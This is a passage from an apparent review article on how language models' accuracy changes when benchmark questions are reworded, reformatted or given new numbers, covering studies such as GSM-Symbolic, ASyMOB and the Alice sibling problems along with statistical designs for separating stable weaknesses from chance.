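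Scores mostly fell when questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The average score over all models and tests was about 59% for the original wording and 54% for the first paraphrase, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. Some of the drop could come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, since Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked them by hand.

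The ranking of the models changed little. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was above 0.9 on every test. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means about 28 pairs swapped order. But most pairs were too far apart to swap, since the models' average scores ran from 24% to 87%, so a high tau doesn't show that closely matched models keep their order. The averages of the top five were within 4 points of one another, and a paraphrased test might well order those five differently.

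More consistent models were not always more accurate. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy rose with answer agreement (correlation 0.79), but among smaller models it fell (−0.51). Six of the small models scored between 22% and 27% on every test, and the six had almost identical scores on each test. We would expect this if all six chose the same option number every time, much like Elazar and colleagues' baseline that always gave the most common answer. These six models may account for much of the negative correlation.

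In both studies, vocabulary and sentence structure changed together, so neither can show which matters more.

### Order and framing

Testers often control for the order of the answer options instead of studying its effect. Lunardi and colleagues kept it fixed, and Choi averaged over eight orders. Testers more often study the effect of the order of the facts in a problem, as *SCHEDBench* did.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, compared several kinds of change on the same problems. They took 19 science, mathematics and economics problems and produced eight versions of each. One was the unchanged original. The others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, expanded it, shortened it, presented it as an exam question, presented it as a business task, or added a contrast with a different scenario. Seven open models from 2025 solved every version once.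 Despite the paper's title, they worked through textbook problems without using any tools.

Each response's score measured its similarity to a reference solution, with a maximum of 1. Academic and business framing hardly changed the scores of most models. Reordering the facts lowered the average score by 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.27 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The added contrast lowered every model's average, by 0.09 to 0.45. But the contrast brings in distracting material, and de Zarzà and colleagues say it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

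The study's main claim is that larger models are less stable. Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, was the most stable of the seven.

| Model | Average size of change in score | Responses within 0.05 of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.143 | 64.5% |
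| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.107 | 67.1% |

The table doesn't support the general claim. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model is steadier on both measures. In the Hermes family, the two measures rank the models differently, and the difference between the models is not statistically significant. Only the Qwen pair fits the claim, and the paper doesn't list that pair's difference as significant either. The Qwen percentages correspond to 121 and 106 responses out of 152 (19 problems in eight versions), a difference of 15.

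The scores also have weaknesses that more problems wouldn't fix. They measure similarity of text rather than correctness, so two solutions to the baker's problem that end in 22 and 72 could score almost the same. Each version was run only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so differences between versions could partly reflect random variation between runs. Responses also stopped at 1,024 tokens, and a model that writes long reasoning may not have reached its answer by then. The study gives fair evidence that distracting contrasts do harm and that the gpt-oss models were less stable than the Qwen models in this setting, but nineteen problems are too few to settle whether size makes models fragile.

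### Symbolic form in mathematics

The notation of a math problem can change while the method for solving it stays the same. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) generated 35,368 problems from 100 university-level ones, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, by making three kinds of change. Symbolic changes insert letters that stand for constants, so e^x might become e^(Fx). Numeric changes replace those letters with numbers. Most of these are template variants, because the answer changes too. Equivalence changes insert complicated expressions that always equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), so the answer stays the same.

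Software checked the answers algebraically and numerically and accepted any correct form, which avoids many of the scoring problems seen with layouts. These are the percentages of problems that eight models solved without running code.

| Model | Original | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
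| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 |

The top three models, all from 2025, kept more than 80% of their original score on the equivalence problems. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 kept about half, and GPT-4o-mini kept less than a tenth. Shalyt and colleagues describe this as a possible "regime shift" in robustness.

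An equivalent version can be harder simply because it takes more work. The tested models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, but a problem may contain several. A model that handles each one correctly 95% of the time would get all five right only 77% of the time in a problem with five. Extra work is a poorer explanation for the effect of the mildest change in the benchmark, which replaces every inserted letter with the number 1. This change lengthens some expressions by only 3 or 4%, yet in some cases it reduced a model's success rate by 50 to 100%.

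### Causes tested by intervention

A pattern in test results can suggest why wording matters, but changing the suspected cause in an experiment gives stronger evidence. Hua and colleagues came close to doing this when they replaced the scoring rule, and most of the variation in average accuracy disappeared. On the multiple-choice tests, though, they also switched from option probabilities to written answers at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

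Su and colleagues tested whether models misread the boundaries between worked examples. When they added a sentence to the prompt that named the separator, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU rose by 14.2 points. This suggests that some of the model's errors came from failing to recognize where one example ended and the next began.

Another suspected cause is memorized benchmark text. A model that saw a test question and its answer during training may recall the answer to the original but fail when the wording changes. Shalyt and colleagues simulated this by putting the original problem and its answer into the prompt, then asking for a variant. On variants that only add the number 1, scores rose by 2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27 for GPT-4o and 43.5 for Nemotron Super, an Nvidia model based on Llama. On variants with three letters or three-digit numbers, the same models gained 2, 5.1 and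 6.8 points.

The experiment supports the claim that leaked originals would do little to raise scores on the harder variants, but it doesn't show how many originals the models had memorized. Memorizing many of them would inflate a model's score on the originals and make its drop on the variants look larger, so memorization could still explain some of the losses in the table.

Training experiments test the more general idea that inconsistency remains because nothing in training discourages it. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to every wording of a question with the answer that most wordings had produced, a method that needs no answer key. Over 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average and F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, by 8.9%. Agreement also improved on formats left out of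 the training, so the models had learned more than the particular formats they were trained on.

Training for consistency doesn't always make a model more accurate. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to solve arithmetic problems by writing short programs, then tested them on template variants with new numbers. After training, the number of problems where Llama solved the original but failed at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212, and the number where it failed the original but solved a variant fell from 167 to 87. Much of the added consistency came from failing every version of the same problem, and the gap between Llama's accuracy on the originals and on the variants only narrowed from 14.4 to 13.7 points.

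### Causes inferred from patterns

Unfamiliar phrasing is an intuitive explanation, and its usual measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the second probability is 0.005, the perplexity is 20. The hypothesis is that models handle high-perplexity prompts worse because little in the training data resembles them.

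The formatting results fit this hypothesis only loosely. GPT-4o did best with "@" between examples, which is an unusual separator. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model correlated only weakly with its effect on another, so no single list of familiar and unfamiliar formats applies to all models. But each model has its own perplexities, so the hypothesis could still be right for each model. A direct test would give a model low- and high-perplexity versions of the same question, matched for length and detail. Even that test would be imperfect, because changing a text's perplexity requires changing its words or layout.

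Splitting numbers into tokens may cause errors in arithmetic. A model may receive 838310 as "838" and "310", and has to treat the two pieces as one quantity. Shalyt and colleagues suspect that this kind of processing hurts performance, because a model that can solve a problem with letters should also be able to solve it with numbers, yet many do worse with numbers. The difference is usually small, however, and o4-mini did 6 points better with numbers. Token splitting also can't explain why inserting the number 1 causes errors, because a single digit can't be split. An experiment could test the effect of token splitting by presenting the same number split in different ways, with everything else unchanged.

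The first words of an answer might also commit a model to a line of reasoning, for example if one wording leads it to begin with "First, subtract" and another with "First, multiply". Some evidence fits this explanation, since writing more gives a model more places to diverge. When Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning and take a majority vote, agreement between paraphrases was about 7% lower than when the models answered directly. But Faghih and colleagues found that long reasoning made newer models more consistent on average, perhaps because those models had learned to check and correct early mistakes. A better experiment would take the opening words of a successful answer, force the model to start with them when given the wording it had failed on, and see whether it then succeeded.

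Su and colleagues also examined attention, which sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token when processing the current one. When looking up entries in a list, models attended more to the tokens that held the answer if the prompt used a good separator. The higher attention may have caused the better results, or something else that the separator changed may have caused both.

Older test questions have had more time to enter training data, so a test's age could help indicate whether models memorized it. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on paraphrases of older tests, but the correlation (−0.33) is based on six tests and is not significant. All six tests came out between 2017 and 2020, well before most of the models, so even the newest test had years to enter the training data.

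### Size, reasoning training and newer models

Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to layout. Su and colleagues found that changing the separator moved Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on a commonsense test by 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B version. Size seems to help more with paraphrased questions. Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent in tests by Faghih and colleagues. An odd separator affects how the model processes the whole prompt, while a paraphrase mainly tests whether the model understands the question, and larger models may have improved more at understanding questions.

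Training models to reason at length appears to help with algebra. DeepSeek-R1, which has this training, kept 85% of its original score on the equivalence problems, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, kept 50%. Zhou and colleagues found no such advantage on arithmetic with new numbers. The reasoning models they tested lost 23 to 25 points on GSM8K variants when writing out their reasoning, and the other models lost 17 to 19. But about 8% of those variants had wrong answers in the key, so even a perfect model would lose about 8 points, and new numbers can make a problem harder. The algebra results are therefore better evidence about changes that don't affect the correct answer.

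Results for more recent commercial models conflict. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test under three conditions: no added prompt, an expert persona and a constrained answer format. No model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. However, GPT-5 made only about 12 to 15 mistakes per condition, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The study also did not reword the questions themselves.

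*Brittlebench* (2026) altered the input more. Changing words or adding context lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, about as much as that of open models. GPT-5 had the largest absolute drops in accuracy, but it ran in its minimal thinking mode, which may have made it less robust.

The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4, and none of them covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on legal classification. On one task, where about half of the 154 cases called for a "yes", it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with a standard prompt containing worked examples, so its accuracy can't have been much above 50%. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% of the cases right. The two prompts aren't equivalent, because the examples add information, but a tester who used only the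 standard prompt would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could barely do the task.

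## Telling a stable weakness from chance

A model that fails some wordings of a problem may fail those wordings consistently, or it may solve the problem only some of the time, whatever the wording. Most rewording studies run each wording once, which makes the two cases look alike.

### Two questions with the same score

Suppose a model answers two questions, each in ten wordings with ten runs per wording, and gets 50 of the 100 runs right on each question.

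| | Wordings 1 to 5 | Wordings 6 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 5 of 10 right in each | 5 of 10 right in each | 50 of 100 |
| Question B | 10 of 10 right in each | 0 of 10 right in each | 50 of 100 |

On question A, the wording makes no difference and each run is like a coin toss, though real counts would vary, mostly between 3 and 7 out of 10. On question B, the wording alone determines the result, so repeated runs of the same wording always agree.

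With one run per wording, a tester would see five right answers on question B, and four, five or six on question A about two-thirds of the time. A less even split wouldn't show which kind of question it was either, because any pattern of ten results could come from a question on which some wordings always succeed and the rest always fail. Faghih and colleagues also counted conflicting responses from single runs, so those conflicts could be due to a stable weakness or chance.

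Deterministic decoding doesn't help and can hide the problem. Each wording of question A then gives one fixed result, which may depend on tiny differences between scores. Five wordings might succeed on every run and five fail on every run, just as on question B. To see the difference, the tester would have to change something trivial, such as a name in the question, which would probably reshuffle the results for question A but not those for question B.

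With random sampling, even a second run of each wording is informative. The two runs always agree on question B. On question A they agree for about half of the wordings, and the chance that they agree for all ten is 1 in 1,024. More generally, the variance of the results splits into two parts. If p_w is the success rate for wording w and p is the average over all wordings,

p(1 − p) = variance of p_w between wordings + average of p_w(1 − p_w)

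Both questions have a total variance of 0.25. All of question A's variance is in the last term, which measures chance, while all of question B's is between wordings.

### Crossing questions, wordings, runs and models

The failures on question B recur, but a stable weakness must also carry over to new questions of the same kind. Testing for this requires a crossed design, in which every model answers every question in every type of wording several times. The types of wording, such as "sale mentioned first" or "laid out as a list", must be the same for all questions so that results can be compared across questions.

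A mixed-effects model can then estimate how much each factor contributes. Let p_mqw be the chance that model m correctly answers question q in wording type w. Then

ln( p_mqw / (1 − p_mqw) ) = μ + a_m + b_q + c_w + d_mq + e_mw + f_qw + g_mqw

and each run is a separate draw that succeeds with probability p_mqw. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance and about 2.2 for a 90% chance. The constant μ is the overall level, and the other terms have these meanings.

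| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_m | how able model m is |
| b_q | how easy question q is for all models |
| c_w | how wording type w affects all models |
| d_mq | model m's particular trouble with question q, in any wording |
| e_mw | model m's particular trouble with wording type w, on any question |
| f_qw | an effect of this wording of this question on all models |
| g_mqw | an effect limited to one model, one question and one wording |

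The tester chooses the models and the wording types, so a, c and e are fixed effects, and the analysis estimates each one separately. The questions are a sample from a much larger pool, so the terms containing q are random effects. The analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution.

A stable weakness to a type of wording appears in e_mw, or in c_w if all the models share it. A large g_mqw also means that failures recur, but these failures don't help predict the result on a new question. With only one run per combination of model, question and wording, g_mqw can't be separated from chance. The term f_qw helps check the paraphrases, because a paraphrase that has drifted in meaning will make every model fail.

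Once each combination has two or three runs, adding questions is usually better than adding runs. Suppose a wording's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a single run adds chance variation of 40 points. With Q questions and R runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is √((0.3² + 0.4²/R) / Q). For a total of 1,000 runs, the standard error is 3.3 points with 100 questions and ten runs each, but 1.8 points with 500 questions and two runs each. The tester can also estimate the effects from half of the questions and check whether they predict the results on the other half.

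### The GSM-Symbolic claim

The difference between weakness and chance is central to a dispute about whether language models reason at all. The dispute began with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template produced 50 variants, making 50 sets of 100 new problems, and each of 25 models answered all 5,000. Variants of the same template aren't equivalent versions of one problem, because their numbers can differ. The prompt contained eight worked examples, and decoding was greedy except for two OpenAI models that didn't allow it.

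Scores differed noticeably between sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. By the paper's count, 21 of the 25 models had a score on the original problems that was at the high end of their range. Changing only names had less effect than changing numbers. Making the problems longer lowered most scores further. When two clauses were added, the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 82.1% to 44.8%.

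Another test added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models, all from 2024.

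| Model | Originals | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The results on ordinary variants only weakly support such a broad claim, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5.

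The results with irrelevant clauses are better evidence of a stable weakness. The drops in accuracy are far too large to be chance, every model in the table had them, and some models did no better even when the prompt included eight solved variants of the same problem. But the weakness is to irrelevant information rather than to wording. Almost every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned to use every number will do well until a problem includes an irrelevant one. Schoolchildren might make the same mistake, but the paper gives no results for them.

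### Was the drop more than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drop on ordinary variants was real by comparing the average score on the 50 sets with the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. But the score on the originals comes from only 100 problems, each attempted once. If a model can solve 80% of such problems, its score on a random 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, about as large as many of the drops.

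Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in 2025. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner that can solve a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, and Gemma 2 9B doesn't. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that variants are harder than originals, because a model that made random mistakes equally often on both would fail the same test.

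Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the 25 models again, all of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each one they fitted

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + β × variant + b_q

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and b_q is the ease of template q. This is a small part of the crossed model. It has a term for each question but none for repeated runs, and each language model has its own separate analysis. To see how much the result depended on the choice of problems, they repeated each analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates.

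Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop, meaning a drop that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Twenty such tests would produce about one false positive on average. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still had a significant drop.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because a drop can be real without being statistically significant. In the new tests, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a drop had to be about 7 points to reach significance. For Phi-3-medium, the results were consistent with anything from an 87% cut in the odds of a correct answer to a 56% increase. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, since all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model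 would show a drop. A single analysis of all 20 models could have tested the shared drop directly.

The two studies also differ on particular models. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop in their results, while Długosz and colleagues found almost no change, from 48.0% to 47.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, so the figure for the base model is probably a copying error. The same kind of error seems to have affected Llama 3 8B, which gained 13.6 points on the variants in their results but lost 7.6 in those of Długosz and colleagues.

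### The effect of larger numbers

The originals might be easier partly because they contain smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at how many digits the answers had and said that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly" in the variants. Długosz and colleagues looked at the whole numbers in the problems and found a clear shift upwards. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

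To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a problem. The baker's problem, with 6, 12 and 50, scores about 3.6, and would score about 6.6 if each number had one more digit (60, 120 and 500). With the original prompt, four of the eight models that had a significant drop made significantly more errors on problems with higher scores. For Phi-2, each extra digit cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter.

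When the analysis took number size into account, the drop on the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers seem to explain much of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini. The ratio of its odds of answering correctly on variants to its odds on originals rose from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop. Gemma 2B's drop lost significance without becoming much smaller, as its ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49.

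Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy because models rarely miscalculate. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But the difference grows over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the variants' rate. That would account for 2.3 points of the model's drop, which was 7.9 points in the first study and 3.4 in the second.

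### Four other prompt formats

If the eight models had a stable weakness to new versions of familiar problems, the drop in accuracy should also appear when the prompt format changes. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples in four formats. Two used ordinary text, one of them with headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. The table shows the change in accuracy from originals to variants in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were significant before any correction for multiple tests.

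| Model | Original format | Simple text | Structured text | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3* | −8.0* | −17.0* | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6* | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4* | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0* | −10.1* | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9* | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | −6.9* | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6* | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
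| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | −8.2* | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −8.5* | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Average | −9.2 | −4.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.3 |

For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the new formats. The drops would probably have shrunk whatever their cause, because Długosz and colleagues retested only the models with the clearest drops, which tends to pick out models whose first result was partly bad luck. Even so, the average drop almost disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, which fits the explanation based on larger numbers. Phi-2 is the clearest example, with a large drop in all three text formats and a negligible one in code.

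Długosz and colleagues also suggest a cause for each model's results, but with weaker evidence. They propose that Gemma 2B has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its drop vanished when the format listed the quantities. But between the two text formats, its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%, while its score on the variants rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, so the gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the originals. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer and solved only 21% and 16% of the originals in the text formats, so its score had little room to drop. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data, which is close to the original claim.

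The re-evaluation's most important limit is that it includes no frontier models. Długosz and colleagues left out GPT-4o, o1 and the other OpenAI models for practical reasons and added no newer ones, so the results don't apply to the systems of 2026. They also didn't retest the irrelevant clauses or the longer problems. Still, the study shows that the drop on ordinary variants was too small and too dependent on the prompt to support a general conclusion about reasoning.

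### The Alice problems

A much simpler problem provides stronger evidence of a stable weakness. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of values for N and M, none above 7, and ran each version at least 30 times per model with several kinds of instructions. The versions are template variants, but changing such small numbers should hardly affect the difficulty.

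Most models gave the right answer less than 40% of the time. The best were GPT-4o (59%), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%), all from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4's average combines very different success rates, a pattern much like that of question B. In 60 runs per version, it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whether or not the instructions encouraged it to think first. If GPT-4 had a 48% chance of success on every version, its success rate over 60 runs would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain results near 0 and near 100%.

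Three control problems helped narrow down the cause. They described the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that almost always failed the original did well on the controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but often failed to count from her brother's point of view.

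Where a model did badly, its most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over many runs would not have helped. Voting helps when errors are random and the right answer is still the most common one.

Nezhurina and colleagues found similar failures in two other versions of the problem, one with both Alice and Bob and one about male and female friends. This supports the view that problems of this kind were hard for these models. It is less clear which numbers will cause a failure, since they identified no feature that the failing versions share. They name the small variety of versions as a key limitation.

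The problem became public in May 2024, so later models may have trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved the original almost perfectly but did badly on the version with Alice and Bob, which was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. To show that a leak could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. It went from almost no correct answers to a high score on that problem, but still failed the version with Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a month after the problem, though, so any leak into its training data must have come late.

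They therefore tested newer models on the version about friends and two harder ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, solved the friends problem in 59% of runs and o1-mini in 53%, with large differences between versions. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training, did much worse. A smaller model trained on R1's output got 94.3% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the three problems and varied only slightly. The paper came out in January 2026, but its newest models date from the first half of 2025.

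### Could the scoring be to blame?

Hua and colleagues showed that strict scoring can make a model seem sensitive to prompt changes when it isn't. Długosz and colleagues used software that looked for the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number, and otherwise took the last number in the response. It could mark a correct solution wrong if the model added a remark containing another number.

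Some responses that broke the format were also wrong, so a more lenient rule would not have marked them correct. In one problem, Liam rents a car for six hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $13, and each later hour costs $26. Phi-2 instead doubled the price every hour and continued to the forty-sixth hour.

Scoring explains differences between formats better than it explains a drop from originals to variants. A format can affect how often the scoring software finds a model's answer, but the same software scored the originals and the variants in the same format. Scoring could therefore cause a drop only if models broke the format more often on variants.

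Errors in extracting the answers are unlikely to explain the Alice results, because the models did well on control problems whose answers were extracted the same way. Nezhurina and colleagues also repeated the test without the formatting instruction and saw the same behaviour. In some of the weaker models, a few right answers came from wrong reasoning. The researchers corrected these by hand, which slightly lowered those models' scores.

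### People also respond to wording

Some sensitivity to wording may be normal even for a careful reader. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested how people and five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters responded to the same changes in instructions. Both groups rated how offensive a text was and chose the emotion it expressed. Each model gave 100 answers for every text and instruction. Ten people did the same task, and each saw only one version of the instruction.

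The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions grow more different. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably noise, because two groups of ten people will differ by chance even if they receive identical instructions. Changing a single conjunction gave a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, about the same as their average, and at most 0.10 for any model. The higher human average therefore doesn't show that people were more sensitive to wording. The effect of wording is easier to see in how much the divergence varied from one change to another, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

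A separate statistical test found that 8 of the 18 changes did affect people's answers, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. These changes included new sets of labels, reversed label order and misspelled labels. Li and colleagues conclude that people are also sensitive to wording, but less affected than models by misspellings and label order.

The finding is of little use for judging arithmetic. Whether a text is offensive is partly a matter of opinion, so a changed answer is not a flip from right to wrong. Some of the changed prompts also weren't equivalent to the originals. If the instruction offers more labels to choose from, we should expect people to spread their answers differently. To excuse the Alice failures in the same way, a researcher would have to show that people also solve the problem with one pair of small numbers and almost always fail it with another.

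### Do the same items fail in newer models?

Within a single model, some questions are consistently harder than others. In the analysis by Długosz and colleagues, the ease of a template varied with a standard deviation of 3.2 log-odds for Gemma 2 9B, while switching from an original to a variant changed the log-odds by only 0.8. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B got the original and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong, on 56 of the 100 templates, compared with only 16 for Phi-2. A model's results on one version of a problem can therefore predict its chances on another fairly well, although how well differs between models.

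It is harder to tell whether a newer model fails on the same items, but some kinds of problems do seem to stay difficult for a while. Irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of both small open models and o1-preview, one of the strongest models of 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, both struggled with the Alice problems. But o1-preview's score fell much less than those of the small models, and o3-mini solved most of the Alice problems it received, so these weaknesses were already shrinking.

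Average failure rates don't show whether a newer model fails the same items as an older one. Even an item-by-item comparison can mislead, because two models can fail many of the same items by chance. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B failed 77% of the GSM-Symbolic variants, and its successor, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, failed 17%. If their failures were independent, Gemma 7B would still have failed about 77% of the items that Gemma 2 9B failed. Only a clearly larger overlap would suggest a shared weakness.

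A newer model can also start passing a published item because the answer was in its training data. A fair test across generations would therefore need new items of the same kind that could not have been in any of the models' training data.

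## Agents given the same task in other words

An agent often turns the words of a request into its first search or tool call, so rewording the request can change what it finds and everything it does afterwards. In a hypothetical example, an office agent receives either "List the suppliers that raised their prices last year" or "List the vendors that put their prices up last year". Given the first request, it searches the company's files for "supplier" and finds the current contracts. Given the second, it searches for "vendor" and finds an outdated list saved under that name. It may then compare the prices and write the summary correctly, but for the wrong companies.

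The environment can limit the harm from a rewording. If the search for "vendor" returns nothing, the agent can see that something is wrong and try "supplier". If the search tool treats the two words as synonyms, both requests lead to the same files. A search that returns the outdated list does more harm because it looks like a success. Suppose a rewording causes a bad first search on 10% of tasks. If the environment exposes four out of five bad searches and the agent recovers each time, the rewording causes failure on only 2% of tasks. The agent can't recover this way when it can't undo its first action, such as issuing a refund.

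### Rewording and tool faults

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' performance drops when their tasks are reworded. The agents were built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of factual questions that require web browsing, files and code, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles an airline customer's request. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. A τ-bench attempt succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

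Each agent attempted every original task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. If Acc_0 is an agent's accuracy on the original tasks and Acc_para its accuracy on the paraphrases, its prompt robustness is

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 51% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues used the same formula for two other disturbances. In one, tools failed with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out or returning a server error. In the other, the tools' names and data formats changed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents, apparently combined across both benchmarks.

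| What changed | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the task | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
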